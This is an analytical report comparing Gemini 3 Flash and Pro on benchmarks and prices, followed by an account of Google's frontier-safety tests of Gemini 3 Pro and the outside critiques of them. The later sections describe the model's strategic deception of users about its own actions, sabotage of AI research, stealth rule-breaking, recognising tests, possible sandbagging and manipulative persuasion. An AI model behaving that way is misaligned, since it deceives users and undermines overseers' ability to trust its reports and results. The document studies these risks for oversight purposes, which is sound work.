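Google's explanation is that Flash had an extra month of post-training (the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text) and so received improvements that Pro lacked at launch, according to TBPN Digest's *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), a summary of an interview. Towards AI's *TAI #184* adds that the Gemini team had hinted at better reinforcement learning, and it predicted that a new Pro would soon overtake Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly did so on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 77%, but it scored only one point more than Flash when Epoch ran SWE-bench Verified.

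The explanation fits the pattern of scores reasonably well. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, and Flash did best on tests of that kind, such as code and grid puzzles. Pro kept a clear lead on Humanity's Last Exam, 3.8 points, which is more than the 2.7 needed to rule out chance.

Pro was also stronger on the hardest mathematics. The two models effectively tied on the main set of FrontierMath, where Flash solved about five fewer of the 290 problems. Aigazine's *Gemini 3 Flash hits 36% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3* reports that Flash fell well behind Pro on Tier 4. Epoch now lists Flash at 17% and Pro at 19% on that tier, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Flash's comes from the corrected version of the test and Pro's from the original.

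Gemini 3 Flash took first place from Gemini 3 Pro on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, because it answered more questions correctly than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested. But its hallucination rate was 91%, slightly worse than Pro's 88%.

This result also weakens the argument that Gemini 3 Pro must be much larger than its rivals because it recalls so many facts, since Flash, a cheaper and faster model, recalled at least as many. Flash may have a very large number of parameters and use only a small fraction of them at a time, or distillation may have given it much of Pro's knowledge. In either case, a high recall score does not reliably indicate how much computation a model needs.

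### Prices per token and per task

Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, and $0.50 and $3 for Flash. Suppose a user submits a long report of 20,000 tokens and the model writes 5,000 tokens, including its reasoning:

- Gemini 3 Pro: 20,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 5,000 × $12/1,000,000 = $0.04 + $0.06 = 10 cents
- Gemini 3 Flash: 20,000 × $0.50/1,000,000 + 5,000 × $3/1,000,000 = $0.01 + $0.015 = 2.5 cents

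Flash therefore costs exactly a quarter as much as Pro here. Kilpatrick's "less than a quarter" is accurate only for prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, for which Google raised Pro's prices to $4 and $18 but announced no similar increase for Flash.

The example assumes that both models generate the same number of tokens, but they often don't. Artificial Analysis accounts for this by measuring the total cost of running each model on its whole index, counting both input and output tokens. Flash cost about half as much as Pro by that measure. Its price per token was a quarter of Pro's, so it must have used roughly twice as many tokens. It generated about 160 million, more than almost any other model Artificial Analysis had tested.

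If Flash wrote 10,000 tokens in the example instead of 5,000, the request would cost 4 cents. Flash would have to write 30,000 tokens, six times as many as Pro, to cost as much as Pro.

Long answers also reduce Flash's speed advantage. Artificial Analysis measured 218 tokens a second for Flash and 128 for Pro. A model that generates text 1.7 times as fast but produces twice as much of it finishes slightly later.

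Google had advertised the opposite, that Flash uses 30% fewer tokens on average than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both findings can be right, because Flash thinks for longer on harder requests. Google measured typical traffic, while Artificial Analysis uses hard exam questions and agent tasks. In Kilo's coding tasks, Flash cost a sixth as much as Pro, which implies it used about a third fewer tokens. Developers can't predict their bill from the price list or someone else's benchmark, and have to try the model on their own work.

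The cost of using a model also depends on how often it succeeds. If a user can recognise failures and try again, and each attempt is independent, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At half the cost per attempt, Flash is cheaper wherever it succeeds more than half as often as Pro, which it does on every test in the table. But failures are easy to recognise only when there is a check, such as running the code. Because Flash tends to guess on factual questions, someone may have to verify each answer, and that labour can cost far more than the tokens.

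Gemini 3 Pro was expensive. Artificial Analysis found that it cost 12% more to run on the index than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used fewer tokens. Google had raised the input price by 60% and the output price by 20%, from the $1.25 and $10 listed in Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5*.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept Gemini 3 Pro's prices and became cheaper to run than its rivals because it generated far fewer tokens. Aigazine's *Gemini 3.1 Pro tops Intelligence Index at 56M tokens* puts the cost of running GPT-5.2 on the February index at $2,304, more than two and a half times the cost of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, although OpenAI charged slightly less than Google for input and only 17% more for output.

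### Later Flash models

Google released four main Flash models between May and September 2026, the first based on Gemini 3 Flash and each later one on its predecessor, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and the model cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. The last column of the table below gives each model's cost for the example of 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens.

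| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | 1.9 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | $0.50 | $3.00 | 2.5 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | $1.50 | $9.00 | 7.5 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | $0.75 | $3.75 | 3.4 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | $10.00 | 7.5 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | 10 cents |

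Gemini 3.5 Flash was better than Gemini 3 Flash but much more expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that it scored 55 on the newer version of the index, against 46 for Gemini 3 Flash, and that running the index on it cost $1,552, or 5.5 times as much as on Gemini 3 Flash. Google had tripled the price per token. The rest of the increase came from input tokens, because the new model took more steps in the agent tests.

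An agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. A 20-step job that adds 1,000 tokens per step therefore uses 210,000 input tokens (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000). Google charges 90% less for resent text that it has stored from an earlier step.

Gemini 3.5 Flash cost 75% more to run than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored two points higher. Google had said that 3.5 Flash often cost less than half as much as competing models. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* concludes that the Flash name no longer implies a clear cost advantage for agent work. The model was still fast, at more than 280 tokens a second.

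Google then cut its prices. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes the current rates as a discount that lasts until the end of the year. Even the discounted rates are higher than those for Gemini 3 Flash.

### The falling price of a given score

The common claim that AI is rapidly getting cheaper refers to the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so it is compatible with Google's rising prices. Buyers who always move to the newest model don't see that saving.

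In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI how quickly the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen. They took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold).

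In Roodman and Bye's main example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 just under 18 months later, a 725-fold drop. This drop was unusually large. At the typical rate of 13-fold a year, the price would fall about 47-fold in 18 months. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

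Flash fits that account, although Google was undercutting its own model. A month after Gemini 3 Pro set a record on the index, a buyer could get within two points of its score for half the cost. At Roodman and Bye's fastest rate, prices would have fallen about 30% in a month. But Flash did not quite match Pro's score, and Google could have released the two models on the same day, so this one price drop is weak evidence about the pace of technical progress.

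Other researchers get very different rates. *The Price of Progress (2025)* cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price per token of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. One likely reason for the gap is that Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers the market more broadly. Zhu's estimate also depends on the choice of tests, and leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training changed it by 0.49 log points, or two-thirds.

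Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than companies cut the price per token. Gemini 3 Flash followed the same pattern. Its output tokens were priced 20% higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and it used more than twice as many on the index, so its output cost at least 2.4 times as much, while its score rose by 13 points.

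All these studies measure what companies charge, not what it costs them to run a model. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors cover AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. Google could have afforded to sell Flash at a loss, and its prices alone can't show whether it did.

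## Google's own tests for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google tested whether the model could do serious damage, for example by helping someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the methods and results. Google concluded that the model was not capable enough to pose a severe risk in any area it tested, although the cybersecurity results set off an early warning.

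### From a threat to a release decision

The rules for these tests are in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind first published it in May 2024 and released version 3, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before Gemini 3 Pro.

Google starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. For cybersecurity, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. One or two experts went through each attack with Google, estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, and judged how much of the work AI might take over.

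Google derives Critical Capability Levels from its threat models. Each level is the smallest set of abilities that could let a model without safeguards pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the cybersecurity level when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

Google also sets lower alert thresholds on tests it repeats regularly, to get a warning before a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind calls this a "safety buffer" in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. A sudden jump in ability could make that assumption wrong, so Google also runs the tests whenever it detects one.

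Google considers the severe risk from a model acceptable if the model hasn't reached any critical level. If the model has passed only an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. Google can release a model that reaches a critical level for misuse only after an internal body approves a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

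A safety case may take into account what rival models can already do. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a release by Google adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

The framework did not require a safety case for Gemini 3 Pro, because the model reached no critical level. The main results were:

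| Area | Gemini 3 Pro | Earlier Gemini models | Alert threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Little help beyond a web search | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the threshold under an older definition | No |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 multi-stage ones | 6 of 12 hard challenges | Yes |
| Manipulation | More persuasive than flashcards | No significant difference | No |
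| AI research | 1.04, where a human-written solution scores 1 | 0.96 | No |
| Misalignment | 3 of 11 awareness challenges, 1 of 4 stealth challenges | The same | Not reported |

Outside groups, which Google does not name, ran their own tests on an earlier, similar version of the model. Google also used an earlier version for its full weapons tests and its misalignment tests, relying on its general benchmarks, which showed no material change in ability between that version and the final one.

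### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it gives people or groups with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI.

Google's simplest tests were multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Google treats a low score as evidence that a model is unlikely to help anyone do such work, but a high score does not show that the model would be useful in a laboratory. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments.

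When a model scores high on such tests, the results cannot rule out danger. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies could once point to below-expert scores as evidence that a model was safe, but AI systems now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

Google also asked the model open-ended questions written with different kinds of attackers and equipment in mind. The answers were mostly accurate, but their main benefit was saving time. They added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that an attacker with limited resources would need.

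Experts then red-teamed the model, which means they played the part of attackers. They split each scenario into stages, summarised what a person could learn about each stage from the internet alone, and tried to get more than that from the model. Google judged the extra help minimal in all four areas. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information. The answers in the other three areas lacked sufficient detail or a correct sequence of steps.

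The outside testers' findings were similar. For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated the model's potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades. For chemical and biological risks, they found that the model might save time for technically trained people but gave others minimal help and sometimes made things worse. The "low to medium resourced" category can include trained people who are short of money and equipment.

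### A laboratory trial with an earlier Gemini

A good written answer may not help a beginner with delicate manual work, so Google considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories (now Active Site). The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. The full results came out in February 2026.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

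Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That is too few successes to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

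The intermediate results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues' best estimate from pooling all the tasks was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

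The trial is only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro. Participants could switch between companies' models, so the main result does not show the effect of any single model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR, which had a researcher help run the trial, adds that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. It also says that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so their own tests are likely to miss the gains from these later tools.

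### A weapons threshold reached in August but not in November

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on 1 August 2025, had reached the alert threshold for weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) bases this assessment mainly on the model's general capabilities and a red-teaming exercise by eight internal and seven external experts. The experts estimated how much the model would improve a motivated attacker's chance of success, and found substantial uplift, or added ability, over web searches in some parts of the process.

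At the time, Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level itself. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model had not. Google then changed the definition in version 3 of the framework, and Gemini 3 Pro was below even the alert threshold.

The old level asked whether a model could give an attacker with few resources a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties. The new one asks how much additional harm to expect in the real world. A simple way to write that quantity is

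additional expected harm = *n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

where *n* is the number of attempts a year, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances that an attempt succeeds without and with the model, and *h* is the harm from a success.

Suppose ten groups attempt an attack each year, and a model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. That tripling might well count as a substantial increase in ability. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the model adds an expected two deaths a year (10 × 0.0002 × 1,000). If a successful attack kills 100,000, the figure is 200. The same uplift could therefore fall below the new level in one scenario and above it in another.

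Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. There is a good case for this, because a model that slightly improves the odds of a practically impossible attack does not need the same safeguards as one that makes a feasible attack easy. The new definition is also broader in one respect, since it covers attackers with medium as well as low resources.

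But the new quantity is harder to measure. Google describes its estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. It publishes neither the scenarios nor a figure for "severe scale", so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

The change of definition also makes it hard to say whether Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than Deep Think. The experts who evaluated Gemini 3 Pro found less uplift, but they were answering a different question. Gemini 3 Pro matched or beat Deep Think on the multiple-choice tests. So the lower alert status is not evidence that it was less capable in this area. Google kept safeguards against weapons-related requests as a precaution.

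### Cyberattacks

Google's cybersecurity tests build on *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), who identified seven typical attack patterns from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and from records of past incidents. They argue that the main danger from AI is that it makes expensive stages of an attack cheap, so they propose tracking the cost of a fixed "basket" of attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

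In these tests, a model must obtain a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a simulated computer system. Google used 50 unpublished challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Twelve of them are hard enough to test an experienced professional. An early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of those 12 in tests published in March 2025. Gemini 2.5 models later solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11.

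In two of the 11 challenges, the model found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts concluded that it could probably have solved both in the intended way, and they counted both as solved.

A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 75 attempts. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

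1 − (1 − *p*)⁷⁵

For *p* = 2%, this is 1 − 0.98⁷⁵, or 78%. A model that fails 98 times out of 100 would usually get credit for the challenge. That is a reasonable rule for a safety test, since an attacker can also try many times, and at 2% would need 50 attempts on average to succeed. But a score of 11 out of 12 doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro can reliably do what a professional can. In a real attack, failed attempts could also alert the defenders.

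The comparison with older models is not quite fair. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and additional tools, including a web search, but it gave the older models more attempts, with 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, those models would solve a challenge at least once 87% and 98% of the time, respectively. Google says it prioritised measuring its newest model accurately over making a strict comparison, which is sensible if the aim is to decide whether to release that model.

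Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges, which put it past the alert threshold. Google then gave it 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, to check whether it had also reached the critical level. Each one requires a model to complete several stages in a row, such as exploring a network and then breaking into a second machine. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges.

A model can do very well on single stages and still fail at all the complete attacks. Suppose an attack has four stages and the model has a 20% chance of completing each one. If it got 75 attempts at each stage separately, it would almost certainly solve all four. But its chance of completing the whole attack in one attempt is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so 75 attempts would produce at least one success only 11% of the time.

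For the same reason, zero successes do not prove that the model can't complete such an attack. Google does not give the number of attempts for the new challenges. If it was again 75, a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 47% chance of failing every time. The chance of 75 failures in a row drops below one in 20 only if the model's chance of success per attempt is above about 3.9%.

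The critical level also concerns uplift, and a skilled attacker could use a model for the stages it handles well and do the rest by hand. Google had similarly said in August that an older set of autonomous hacking tests could not rule out uplift in phases of an attack that the tests did not cover. The new challenges partly address this gap because they cover all seven attack patterns. Google's cybersecurity experts also reviewed the results before deciding that the model was below the critical level. The outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones.

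The evidence suggests that Gemini 3 Pro probably could not have reliably carried out sophisticated attacks by itself. It does less to rule out that the model could have saved a capable attacker a lot of work. Google called the results on the new challenges preliminary and kept its safeguards against cyber misuse in place.

### Manipulation

Google made harmful manipulation a separate area in version 3 of the framework. A model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes matters, to the point of causing severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory because research on the subject is new.

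Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a site for online studies. Of these, 421 talked to an AI model that was told to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google measured how much each person's stated opinion changed, and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

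The Gemini models were significantly more effective than the flashcards on most measures. The largest odds ratio for Gemini 3 Pro on changes in belief was 3.6. If 20% of the flashcard readers had changed their minds, their odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The odds for people who talked to the model would be 3.6 times as high, or 0.9, which means about 47% of them would have changed their minds.

Google found no significant difference in effectiveness between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study could easily have missed a small one. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models, and about half of each group changed their behaviour, a gap of less than ten percentage points could be due to chance. Google also reports that the results were not near the alert threshold, but does not say what the threshold is.

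Google also tested how often the models tried to manipulate people. It used records from the study, along with simulated conversations in which a chatbot played a user with a decision to make. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google saw no evidence that this made the model more persuasive and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour.

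The lack of extra persuasion is reassuring about deliberate misuse, which is what the critical level covers. It is less reassuring for ordinary users, who presumably don't want a chatbot to try to manipulate them, even if it fails. A short online study also can't show what happens when someone relies on a model for months.

Outside testers instead examined whether malicious users could get the model to produce extremist material or content that harms democracy. They used about 75,000 prompts and, with their own automated classifier, found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. They did not test whether the model's answers would persuade anyone.

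### AI research

Google also tests whether its models could speed up AI research, because faster progress would leave companies and governments less time to respond to new risks. It defines two critical levels. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

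For both, Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that each take a skilled person several hours. It left out two that need internet access and gave the model 32 hours on each of the other five, split into 16 two-hour attempts. The score for most tasks is the best result from 16 attempts, and a score of 1 matches a solution written by a person. Google ran 24 attempts per task and repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them to estimate the uncertainty in the scores.

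Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, compared with 0.96 for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The gain over the Gemini 2.5 models came mainly from two tasks, on which it scored roughly twice as high. One was to predict how a model's performance changes with its size and training, and the other was to make a training program run faster.

A model can match the human solutions and still be "substantially below" the alert threshold because the tasks are short and self-contained, and a score based on the best of 16 attempts is a poor guide to a typical one. Researchers must also choose which problems to work on, coordinate with colleagues and pursue projects for months. Google argues that a model unable to excel even on these narrow tasks is unlikely to transform the whole job. That was plausible at a score of 1.04, but the argument gets weaker as scores rise, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 1.27 in Deep Think mode three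 months later.

Google inferred from Gemini 3 Pro's low RE-Bench score that the model could not substantially speed up AI progress, but it did not measure acceleration directly. The framework also allows Google to use more direct evidence from its own laboratories. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) listed two findings of this kind for a much later model. The model did not significantly accelerate AI research from end to end, and it automated some parts of the research with people still involved.

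Outside testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could secretly sabotage AI research. They found that it was more capable of this than earlier Gemini models but could not consistently carry out complex, multi-step sabotage. They concluded that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way on its own while working inside Google.

### Deception and human control

Google argues that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about its own circumstances and use them. The other is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing.

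Google tests situational awareness and stealth with challenges that give the model a goal. In one situational awareness test, the model must notice and change a setting that limits the length of its answers. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer-support agent and can get through more requests if it breaks the company's rules without getting caught.

Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had in August. These results are good evidence that the model could not reliably deceive its overseers at the time. But the safety margin can shrink quickly. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had consistently solved. Google still placed it below the alert threshold because its other results were uneven.

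The misalignment levels are also exploratory. Google has no release rule tied to them, so a model that reached one would not automatically fail the framework's test for deployment.

These challenges measure what a model can do when instructed to. Outside testers looked at what Gemini 3 Pro tends to do when deception would give it an advantage, and found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". In their tests, strategic deception meant misleading a user or developer about the model's own actions.

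Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations when the model works as an agent. They considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. The same tendency would be a bigger problem in a more capable successor, so findings like this have to be checked again with each new model.

### Signs that the model recognised tests

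All of Google's conclusions depend on Gemini 3 Pro having done its best in the tests. A model that detects it is being tested could deliberately do badly to avoid looking dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. Google ran automated checks for this in every area and manually reviewed transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests. It found no examples.

It did find several transcripts in which the model clearly recognised that it was an AI in an artificial environment. In one, the model reasoned that the task was probably a test of whether it would change its own settings. In another, the model noticed an inconsistent time, attributed it to the simulation and continued without mentioning it.

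Google also found at least one example of test awareness in material from the model's training. When a situation seemed contradictory or impossible, the model's written reasoning sometimes became emotional, and it once included the line "My trust in reality is fading". This behavior resembles Karpathy's argument with the model about the date and gives some support to Blair's guess that the model mistook ordinary requests for tests, though it does not show that training caused the habit.

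A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, so a poor result, such as zero out of 13, is less convincing. A score such as 11 out of 12 isn't open to this doubt, because a model can't pretend to have an ability it lacks. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model held back, and it might even try harder if it knows it is being scored.

The best check on sandbagging is to read the model's reasoning, but this works only if the reasoning is readable and honest. Google rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's answer, no worse than for the previous generation. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks harmless may learn to write it without changing its behaviour. Google avoided most kinds of training that could teach the model to hide its reasoning, so with minor exceptions it rewarded only the model's results and penalized its reasoning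 only for length.

Google concluded from this that the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model works on problems it needs to reason through. That inference is reasonable, but the percentages alone don't establish it, because a clear and relevant explanation can still leave out the real reason for an answer. On easier problems, the model may not need the written steps, so they may show little about how it reached its answer.

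## How outsiders judged safety and disclosure

Outsiders can check a company's safety tests only if it publishes them promptly and in enough detail. Google published its tests of Gemini 3 Pro much more promptly than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so critics objected mainly to what it left out. Independent groups also ran their own tests, and some found weaknesses that were hard to spot in Google's documents.

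### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a short one 22 days later and added details of specific safety tests on 28 April, according to TIME. By then it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed in 2024. Signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outside bodies had taken part in testing, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. In April, Fortune (2025) had reported that the missing model card broke a separate promise Google made to the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models.

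Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, had said in April that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow at the full launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes a similar policy of publishing one detailed technical report per model family after general release.

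This defence is only partly convincing. The promise to report publicly, as Nolan and TIME quote it, has no deadline, so Google may still have kept it by reporting late. But Google told TIME that the UK institute had received the model only after its release, and the April document mentioned outside testers without naming them. The "experimental" label is also a weak defence for a model that anyone can use.

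The lawmakers asked Google to count public availability as deployment, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their work. Gemini 3 Pro was also a preview, but this time Google published the model card and the framework report with the model. Google used outside testers' findings in deciding to release the model, so at least some testers had access before the launch. However, it made no promise about when it would publish future reports.

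### What Google left out

In *Gemini 3: Model Card and Safety Framework Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the framework report "highly frustrating to read" and complained that Google had withheld figures readers needed to check its conclusions. Mowshowitz did not think Gemini 3 Pro posed a frontier-level danger or that Google had been wrong to release it.

The manipulation study is the clearest example. Google gave odds ratios of 3.44 and 3.57 for the model's effect on people's beliefs, compared with flashcards, but did not say how many flashcard readers changed their minds. Without that baseline, it is hard to judge the size of the effect from an odds ratio. If 1% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.57 would mean that 3.5% of the people who talked to the model did so, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. If the baseline was 50%, the figure would be 78%, a gain of 28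 points.

Mowshowitz also objected that the study changed several things at once. Google DeepMind had told the chatbot to persuade and also given it a list of manipulative techniques, so the results can't show how much the techniques added to ordinary persuasion. Both objections are sound. But Mowshowitz's inference that the unpublished figures on manipulation must be bad doesn't follow, since companies withhold harmless figures too.

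A second objection was that Google's framework report identifies the outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on launch day that Google had named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and IT Brief UK reported that the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in the safety reviews. But Google did not say which group ran which test, so readers can't tell who found the "substantial propensity for strategic deception" or ask that group how often it occurred. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review pointed out that named testers could at least confirm that Google had described their findings correctly.

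Google also published no results from its tests of the safeguards. It says internal and external teams continually try to get around them, and that its cybersecurity safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed", but gives no success rates. This matters less than it would for a more dangerous model, because Google had concluded that Gemini 3 Pro would be acceptable even without safeguards. Still, Google lists vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) as one of the model's main risks. It says the problem has improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gives no evidence that readers can check.

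Mowshowitz was also suspicious of the change in the weapons threshold, because Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the old threshold and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new one. Google disclosed the change, but it could also have judged Deep Think under the new definition. If Deep Think had fallen below the new threshold too, readers would know that the change in definition alone could explain the different results.

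Some of the objections are weaker. Mowshowitz complained that Google had cited a laboratory trial without giving its results, but Google had only preliminary results at the time. He was also troubled that the model had found unintended shortcuts in two hacking challenges. Google reported both cases and judged that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier.

Mowshowitz disagreed with Google about the cyberattack risk itself. He believed that Gemini 3 Pro probably gave attackers substantial help and that Google was playing this down. Part of the evidence was a recent report from Anthropic. Criminals had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80% to 90% of the tasks in real attacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. That case involved a different company's model, but it shows the kind of partial help that Google's tests of complete attacks could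 not rule out.

Mowshowitz was more worried about everyday use. He called the model "seriously misaligned in many ways" because it seemed to pursue the goals of its training at the expense of the conversation, which would explain its invented facts and flattery. Google's framework does not cover such faults, because they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so a model can pass every test in the framework and still be unreliable.

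### The content-safety table

Google's model card covers more ordinary harms, such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous medical advice. Google DeepMind used automated tests to compare Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three months later did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Test | Better if | Gemini 3 Pro compared with 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with 3 Pro |
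|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | Lower | −10.4 | +0.10 |
| Safety in other languages | Lower | +0.2 | +0.11 |
| Safety of answers about images | Lower | +3.1 | −0.33 |
| Tone of refusals | Higher | +7.9 | +0.02 |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | +3.7 | −0.08 |

The table is easy to misread because a minus sign means an improvement in four rows and a decline in the fifth. Google's footnote explains the direction only for tone. Readers can infer it for the other rows from the label "non-egregious", which Google attaches to results that got worse. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that nearly all of the losses were either false alarms or not serious.

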